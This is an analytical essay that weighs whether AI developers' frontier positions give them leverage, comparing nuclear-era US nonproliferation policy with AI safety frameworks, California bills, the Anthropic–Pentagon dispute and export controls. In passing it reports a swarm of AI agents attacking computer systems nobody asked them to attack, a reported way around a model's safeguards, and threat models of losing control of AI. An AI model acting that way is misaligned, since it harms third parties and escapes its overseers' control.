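Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that the United States went to extraordinary lengths throughout the nuclear age to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. Its methods included treaties, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action, and it used them against friends as well as enemies. This is evidence of effort, but the effort could have made little difference.

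Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that American sanctions deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes after Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, but did not halt existing programmes. His book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) counts only 3 successes in 22 cases in which a programme was already under way. Miller attributes this low success rate to deterrence, because governments that feared sanctions tended not to start programmes and only the most determined were left to be punished. The book adds that the threat worked best on countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade, aid or troops.

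The other contributors to the ISSF discussion were mostly persuaded but raised problems of timing. Julia Macdonald pointed out that the main exporting countries began coordinating their controls in the same years. Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had come into force in 1970, so its effects are difficult to separate from those of the American laws. Countries that depend on the United States are also often under its protection, and may have less need for a bomb.

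Individual cases help because they show what officials were worried about:

- **Sweden** started a nuclear energy programme in the 1940s partly so that it could make bombs. Its reactors used American heavy water, and diverting them to weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 its engineers had concluded that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense, which brought American inspections too.
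- **Taiwan** imported over 80% of its energy. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials present said that it had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.
- **South Korea** wanted a plant for extracting plutonium. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors. South Korea gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s, as did Taiwan.

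The Taiwanese meeting is the strongest evidence of the three, because the officials themselves gave fuel as the reason. But Washington also threatened to withdraw aid and military protection from Taiwan and South Korea, and those threats may have mattered more than fuel. Sweden had other reasons to stop, and Miller counts American supply as only one significant factor.

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear exports did more harm than good. Fuhrmann found that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to seek the bomb. Miller counted only countries that were building or running power reactors, and found no clear link. Of the countries that sought nuclear weapons after 1954, four of the nine with such reactors succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. These are too few cases to support a firm conclusion. Many of the agreements in Fuhrmann's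 data were with countries that never built a power reactor, so both findings can be true.

Miller also suggests why reactors might not help a country that wants a bomb. He examined sixty American intelligence assessments of weapons programmes and found that analysts underestimated the programme in about 15% of the assessments of countries with power reactors, and in 52% of the others. Countries with reactors were also about three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year.

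### Who gave way and who did not

If a lead gives a country influence mainly over those that depend on it, the countries that gave up their weapons plans should be the ones that needed American supplies or protection and had no good alternative.

| Country | What it wanted from the United States | Other ways to a bomb | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Reactor fuel, defence | Few | Gave up its programme |
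| South Korea | Reactors, fuel, defence | Few | Gave up its programme |
| Sweden | Heavy water, then enriched uranium | Its own industry, at high cost | Never began a full programme |
| Britain | Information, money, defence | Its own scientists and plants | Gave up ore and its right of consent; tested in 1952 |
| France | Defence | Its own reactors, running on natural uranium | Tested in 1960 |
| Israel | Political support, later arms | A reactor and other help from France | Built an undeclared arsenal |
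| Pakistan | Aid | Enrichment technology from Europe | Tested in 1998 |
| Soviet Union | Nothing it could not do without | Its own industry, and spies | Tested in 1949 |

The pattern fits most of these cases, but Pakistan depended on American aid and built a bomb anyway. Washington imposed sanctions in the late 1970s, then set them aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because it needed Pakistan's help. When Israel, South Africa and Pakistan went ahead despite American objections, American officials tried instead to persuade them to keep their weapons hidden and untested, according to H-Diplo/ISSF. A supplier has leverage over a dependent state only if it is willing to cut off the supply, and it may need that state's help with something more urgent.

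South Africa had a different reason to ignore the pressure. Its leaders believed they would face sanctions over apartheid even if they stopped their weapons programme, so giving way would have gained them little.

The outcome also depended on what the United States asked for. Britain relied on it as much as many of the countries that gave way, and conceded ore and the right of consent, but would not give up the bomb. Sweden could probably have built one if it had been willing to pay for it. Calling a country "able to build for itself" is therefore partly a judgement about how much its government wants the weapon, which is easier to make after the fact.

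The leverage also shrank as other countries began to sell nuclear technology. In 1978 the United States began requiring buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, not just those it had supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which brings together the main exporting countries, adopted the same condition only in 1992. In the meantime, a government that disliked the American terms could look for another seller.

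## What AI developers claim, and how far the comparison holds

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective in addressing the social impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It added that arguing for good policies and for safety would not be enough, but did not explain why.

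Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, explains more of the reasoning in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. The document calls Anthropic's strategy a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that position to others. American officials reasoned in much the same way about the bomb, though Anthropic seeks only to be among the leaders. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, usually have competitors close by.

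Google DeepMind has made the claim less directly. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, hopes that DeepMind and Google can be "a role model", according to Fortune. He also said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, and that rules work only when most nations agree to them.

OpenAI has since become more modest. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, did not repeat the line about the cutting edge, and wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". But the Charter was still on the company's website that June. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Because OpenAI left the details to later agreements, a competitor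 would be unwise to rely on this promise. Acheson's committee similarly left Washington to decide when to stop making bombs.

### The four routes the companies name

The companies expect a frontier position to help them through research, norms, market pressure and credibility with lawmakers.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest account of the research route. Anthropic argues that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. It considers paid access to another company's model insufficient because researchers must be able to train models and examine their insides. If AI proved impossible to make safe, Anthropic says it would gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that institutions could act. *The Checklist*, an essay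 written from inside the company, likewise treats falling behind in capabilities as a threat to safety work.

Research can make the world safer without giving anyone leverage. If a rival adopts a safety method because it works, the method's developer has not made it accept anything it would otherwise have refused. Evidence from a frontier model can also be hard for outsiders to check, as American claims about denatured fuel were in 1946.

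The second route is to set norms that others copy. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic says it wants to "constantly set the industry bar" for safety and security and drive other developers to do the same, which it calls a "race to the top". The closest atomic parallel is the United States' drafting of proposals for international control. But a competitor can copy the wording of a safety policy without adopting its expensive measures.

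Market pressure is meant to deal with reluctant competitors. If a leading company shows that its models can be safe and good, customers may demand the same from other companies. *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that this can bring some improvements, because unreliable models upset customers and companies hurry to fix them. But this works best for faults that customers notice and dislike. A business that uses a model to write software has little commercial reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

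Of the ways developers claim to gain influence, credibility with lawmakers bears most directly on actual rules. Askell and colleagues write that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over both policy and industry norms. Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements tied to what models can do, and would support state laws until Congress acted. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that in July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would check frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. His model was FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbroking firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

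Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found Anthropic's 2023 account unpersuasive. In his notes, he asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work and how the company would deal with governments. He also thought the company needed to explain how its founders, funders and staff would resist the enormous incentives to speed up. The "race to the top" is a partial answer to his question about other labs, but not to the one about incentives, because the strategy works only if a company keeps up with its competitors.

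### The version for states

AI developers make the same argument about countries. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote in Google's February 2025 statement *Responsible AI* that "democracies should lead in AI development". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a detailed case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries in return for their support, an exchange Amodei compared to Atoms for Peace. He argued that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually do better by accepting this bargain than by competing.

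Amodei's plan combines denial, threat and trade. The comparison with Atoms for Peace supports the part about sharing benefits. It supports the last step much less, because the Soviet Union, the adversary in that case, accepted nuclear rules only after it had largely caught up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He wanted the United States to get well ahead in the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Once China could see that it would lose, Washington would offer a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of the technology, and China would accept limits on its spread. A "healthy lead" would also let the United States slow down for safety, to make sure that its AI did what people intended.

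In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that this plan needs several things to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence before China started a war to prevent it. It would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting American terms, or disarm and overthrow it with acceptable losses. The United States would also have to care about safety once it was ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

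Another reason for doubt is that Stalin did not give in when he lost the race to the first bomb in 1945. Aschenbrenner could answer that Stalin had time to catch up, and that a country behind in superintelligence might not. If so, Beijing would have even more reason to act before the race was over. It would also have to trust a promise of non-interference that nobody could stop the United States from breaking, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem.

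Rendall and colleagues also question whether there is a race to win. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and much of the lobbying that portrays it that way comes from American technology companies. But in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. American leaders made a comparable mistake about Germany during the war, and their fear that Germany would build the bomb first helped to start the Manhattan Project.

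### Sabotage, or a deal to let others catch up

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would act against a country that tried to gain a monopoly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises their idea of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If each power can attack the computing infrastructure that the others need, no power can expect to reach superintelligence alone, and the threat of attack may deter them all from trying.

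In 1945 the Soviet Union could spy on the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge but had no practical way to destroy them. A country with skilled hackers might now damage a data centre on another continent without sending aircraft. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough, though, and an air strike on a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous. They also think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop. Even so, a country that hopes to set terms from a position of strength has to allow for the chance that its rivals will attack before it reaches that position.

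Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also doubt that leaders would stay careful. They warn that officials in a close race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. That would undermine the argument for building first even if the lead did bring influence, because whoever gained the influence would have stopped being careful to get it.

AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends nearly the opposite of a race. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up. Each country remains able to destroy the other's AI computing hardware. The six authors do not expect the winner of the present race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone for safety. They present Plan A as a recommendation, not as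 their best guess about what will happen.

Making research public would remove one obstacle to arms control that Coe and Vaynman found, the risk that inspectors would steal secrets. But the leader would have to give up its advantage, and it could not take back what it had published. In 1946 the United States refused to share even a much smaller part of its knowledge before controls were working. Plan A might still be easier to accept for a country that expected to lose its lead soon anyway.

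### How researchers use the Baruch case

Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Those that discuss the Baruch Plan mostly treat its failure as a warning. She reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2025 that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that rivals will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

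That is sensible advice, but Stalin would probably have refused a fairer plan too. A fair proposal may be necessary for agreement but not sufficient.

The RAND researchers contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they say became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable situation would look like. If they are right, a country in the lead should expect agreement only when its rival is catching up.

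Rendall and colleagues mention the Baruch Plan only briefly. They note that proposals to concentrate advanced AI research in one international body face some of the same obstacles as the international control of atomic energy. They are more hopeful about cooperation on safety research, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. There is a precedent for this from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But Hatz cites work by Jeffrey Ding showing that sharing more complex safety technology requires a lot of trust, because each side may expose sensitive information.

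Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than an agency with limited, targeted powers. The later success of reactor inspections fits this view. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty.

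*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that the comparison does more harm than good because it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) argues that whether the comparison holds depends on the kind of AI. A nuclear-style system might suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes large resources to acquire, and relies on physical equipment that can be monitored. AI with minimal risks might need only something like the governance of the internet.

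Hatz replies that comparing two very different things can still be useful, because the differences show which old policies will not work.

### Where a developer is weaker than Washington was

Truman could offer to dismantle bombs or, with the Senate's agreement, commit the United States to a treaty. A company can offer to hold back its own models, but it cannot make promises for its competitors or its government. This counts against the developers' claim to influence whenever a rule has to bind other countries.

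A company cannot threaten anyone with force either. It loses little by this, since the United States got almost nothing from Moscow while it alone had atomic bombs. A competitor may find it easier to deal with a leader that cannot attack it, whereas Soviet officials had to wonder whether American inspectors were choosing targets. This advantage disappears when the argument is applied to states, because Amodei's coalition would seek military superiority. James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems applies well to 1946, doubts that even superintelligence would make nuclear deterrents useless. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures.

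The narrowness of the lead matters more, because a developer only months ahead has little to trade and cannot pause for long without losing its place. Secrecy is unlikely to widen the gap much. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. Rival teams would stay close behind, and the leader would have hardly any time for extra safety work.

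But a short lead should also make the leader want rules more. Baruch could accept failure calmly because he expected American dominance to last for decades. A developer that may fall behind next year has more to gain than the United States did from limits that bind everyone now, although it has less power to obtain them.

Verification is also harder for AI. The inspectors of 1946 would have looked for mines and enormous factories, but a trained model is a computer file that anyone can copy. Many researchers therefore want to monitor advanced chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Hatz also describes a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks governments could reduce the problem to the level they managed in nuclear agreements if they focused on hardware and developed the methods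 early. The difficulty of verification weakens any leader's chances of an international agreement, but it matters less for a domestic law, because a regulator can demand a company's records.

Nuclear technology also resembles AI in having had no obvious line between peaceful and dangerous uses. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that most proliferation crises were arguments about where that line lay. Governments settled it by negotiation, so the lack of an obvious line in AI is a smaller obstacle than it looks.

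### Where a developer is stronger

A frontier developer can sell what it makes. It could offer AI services to buyers who accept rules in exchange, as Washington later did with reactors and fuel. Sales also pay for research and lobbying. In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

Commercial value helps a developer gain influence, but it also makes it harder to use that influence for caution. Stopping bomb production might have made the United States less secure, but it would not have lost the country any customers. A developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor, which is the incentive that worried Matuschak. And because AI is profitable, companies will build it even if they have nothing to fear from each other.

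AI developers are subject to a government, and this difference from the atomic case helps their claim most. No authority could make Truman hand over his bombs or make Stalin admit inspectors. But Congress can require every developer in the United States to follow the same rule from the same day, and courts can punish those that do not, so no developer has to go first and trust the others to follow. A developer that wants such a rule has to persuade legislators, who may well want its advice, rather than a hostile rival.

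This advantage has limits. A national law does not bind developers abroad, and Rendall and colleagues note that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. The government can also ignore a developer or impose rules the developer dislikes. A developer may not need to be at the frontier to be heard, since legislators also listen to professors, campaigners and voters. A law that a leading company supported is evidence for the claim only if the company's technical position helped to pass it.

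A developer also has power over customers who depend on its product. It can refuse to serve those who break its terms of use, much as Washington could cut off Taiwan's reactor fuel. This may work well where switching to another model would be slow or expensive. But when several companies sell similar models, many customers can leave, as buyers of nuclear technology did when other countries began to sell it. The terms also don't apply to rival developers that train their own models.

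## What frontier positions have bought AI developers so far

Frontier developers have spent about three years asking rivals, legislators and the American government for rules, or for relief from them. Their success can be judged by the same test as Washington's in 1946. One way to apply that test is to check whether groups without a frontier model got as much in the same dispute.

### Safety policies that rivals adopted

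A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties its safeguards to the measured capabilities of its models. For example, a developer might promise to protect a model better against theft once tests show that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

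A few days later, 16 companies signed commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework, define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Within two years, the law required a company's main competitors to adopt the kind of policy it had written for itself.

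This is the best case for the developers' claim, and Anthropic's position probably helped, because rivals could not easily dismiss the policy as the work of people who had never trained a large model. But organisations without a frontier model did much of the work. METR, a non-profit that tests models, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy. The British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. According to the White House (2024), American officials had obtained voluntary commitments on AI from 15 leading companies earlier in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024.

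The rivals may also have given up little, since each company set its own thresholds and could rewrite its policy. In February 2025 Google added that its adherence to its policy might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's safety information. Google said it was keeping the promises.

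Anthropic loosened its policy too. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, alleged that the third version had dropped the company's promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He added that Anthropic had been the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contained nothing binding about models used inside the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

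Rivals readily copied the idea of having a policy but were slower to commit to stopping, and Anthropic eventually withdrew its own promise to stop. A company that pauses alone can lose customers, so each had a reason to make its caution depend on its competitors'. SB 53 only partly fixes this, because a developer must follow its own framework but may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

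### Two California bills

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. His first, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and publish safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have made them liable if their carelessness led to a catastrophe. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53 kept the requirement to publish safety plans but left out most of the liability.

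| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it shortly before the final vote |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it; trade associations it belongs to opposed it |
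| Encode | Co-sponsored it | Co-sponsored it |

In July 2024 Anthropic asked California state senator Scott Wiener to amend his AI safety bill, SB 1047, by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener made both changes. Few outsiders can get a bill rewritten in this way, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the weakened bill. OpenAI and Google had wanted a veto, and so had several members of Congress from California and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had no frontier model.

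Credit for SB 53 is harder to assign. Before Anthropic endorsed the bill, a panel of academics appointed by Newsom had recommended more transparency from developers, and three advocacy groups were already sponsoring it. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, an analysis from late 2025, Leicht judges that the bill's success was "somewhat politically overdetermined either way". Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic had played a key role when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and that it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

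They could both be right, because a company's private conversations with legislators leave fewer traces than a sponsor's campaign. Leicht himself says an endorsement can help because politicians reason that if Anthropic can live with a rule, the rule cannot be too damaging to the industry. Encode could not offer that reassurance because the law would not apply to Encode. But a developer somewhat behind the frontier could have offered it if the law covered its models.

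OpenAI also got a little of what it asked for, since the final law lets California accept some federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own.

### Two conditions the Pentagon refused

In the reactor trade, the United States had leverage over buyers that needed its fuel. Anthropic was in a comparable position with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. These facts, and most of the facts about the dispute that followed, come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

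In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It believed Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that the department had many other vendors and none would ever hold a veto over it. He threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or to treat it as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused two days later. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply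 chain risk.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other developer's. Anthropic also could not technically enforce its restrictions on the department or directly see how the department used Claude. But Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling did not get Anthropic the conditions it wanted.

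On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the department's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found that the department "had ample support" for seeing a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in Clearinghouse's database of court cases still listed it as ongoing in November.

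Thayer (2026), defending the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a think tank close to the administration, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker one for forbidding defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth had done in February. CCIA, an industry association, also objected to the appeals ruling, warning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

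Claude's quality did give Anthropic some influence. The department kept negotiating immediately after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and by August the government was discussing sensitive uses of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. But the department kept its demand for all lawful uses. Civil-liberties groups, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on Anthropic's side, and they obtained no limits on military AI either. Anthropic's only advantage over them was that it could withhold its own product, which is of limited use against a buyer with other suppliers.

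### A voluntary executive order

Anthropic's model Mythos had more effect on the White House than the company's lobbying did. In the spring of 2026, the model's ability to find software flaws alarmed people outside the company. When reporters learned in May that the White House was considering government tests of powerful models before release, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group with no model of its own, called Mythos a "wakeup call". Its statement, reported in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), described the move as recognition that large technology companies could not regulate themselves.

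Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it directed three federal agencies to devise classified tests of what models could do in cyberattacks and to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may submit covered models to the government up to 30 days before release. Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) reports that the White House reviewed the arrangement with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

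Participation is voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, and that the administration reportedly edited it to meet industry concerns. Industry and White House officials had objected to an earlier draft, according to the accounting firm EY. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

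Trump treated the national lead in AI as a reason to regulate less, although developers expect a lead to make governments listen to their warnings. American officials in 1946 similarly treated the atomic monopoly as a reason to wait. Industry influence loosened the order, but the public record doesn't show how much of that influence came from frontier developers rather than investors and other technology companies. Anthropic did not get the regulator it had proposed to screen advanced models before release, and campaigners did not get the binding rules they wanted.

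The order still offers some support for the research route, since officials reacted to a danger they could see in an actual model. But Anthropic produced that evidence by building the dangerous model.

### Nearly three weeks off the market

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed it could act without any company's consent. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign national, including those it employed, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its newest widely available model. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

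According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly told officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It complied with the directive but warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

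Lutnick had used a different process. Mayer Brown points out that the department had for years advised companies that giving customers remote access to software was not an export. The firm adds that a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds was unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The department relaxed the rules for some users of Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls a few days later. In return, according to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to actively look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

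This gave Anthropic a part in working out how the government handles new models, the kind of role that developers hope a frontier position will bring. But Anthropic accepted this role as a condition of getting its products back on sale, so the government had the leverage. Mayer Brown describes another developer that took on a similar role without a ban. It previewed its new models for officials and, at their request, released them first to a small group of partners. An advocacy group could hardly have obtained the same role, if only because it has no models whose release it could delay.

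Anthropic said the industry needed "a consistent way to assess and fix" such weaknesses, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

### The draft bill that leaked

Anthropic was by then promoting its own proposal for federal law, the Advanced AI Framework. Its staff turned this into a draft bill, which Politico obtained and reported on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms:

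- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.
- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
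- An evaluator who found an imminent risk of this kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
- Federal law would override some state AI laws.

In this case, Anthropic's position gave it access to policymakers. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that it had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his explanation.

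The sharpest critics were people who usually want the same things as Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. In June, for example, the Commerce Department had taken two models off the market in an evening without showing that anyone was in imminent danger. Under Anthropic's draft, it would have had to meet a far higher standard. The draft would therefore have given Anthropic both the clear legal process it had asked for and protection against another such removal.

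Hashim also thought it undercut the company's whole argument for leading, which was that being included in policy discussions would let it press for adequate rules. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace state laws.

A spokesperson at first defended the draft as sensible policies that Congress should act on. Cimino added that it left out some of what the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled it better. In December he said he had not read the draft himself and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes,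 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

A frontier developer got its preferred wording in front of legislators, and advocates without a frontier model got the developer to promise changes within a week, but neither had obtained a federal law.

### Asking rivals to slow down

A leader that wants its competitors to accept limits can also ask them directly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder were among them. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a more detailed proposal. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a recent incident had shown how badly this could go: a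 swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He suggested three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
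3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step left the company less exposed than pausing would have, and it would make later promises easier to verify. The American and Soviet governments found no such first step in 1946.

Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, both responded favourably. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described this as a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing the companies to speed up. The same month, OpenAI called for US-led standards, in line with the American standards body Hassabis had proposed in July. By the autumn, the three leading developers were therefore asking for broadly similar things.

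AI developers' frontier positions have so far gained them the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. The one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but Trump described it only as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

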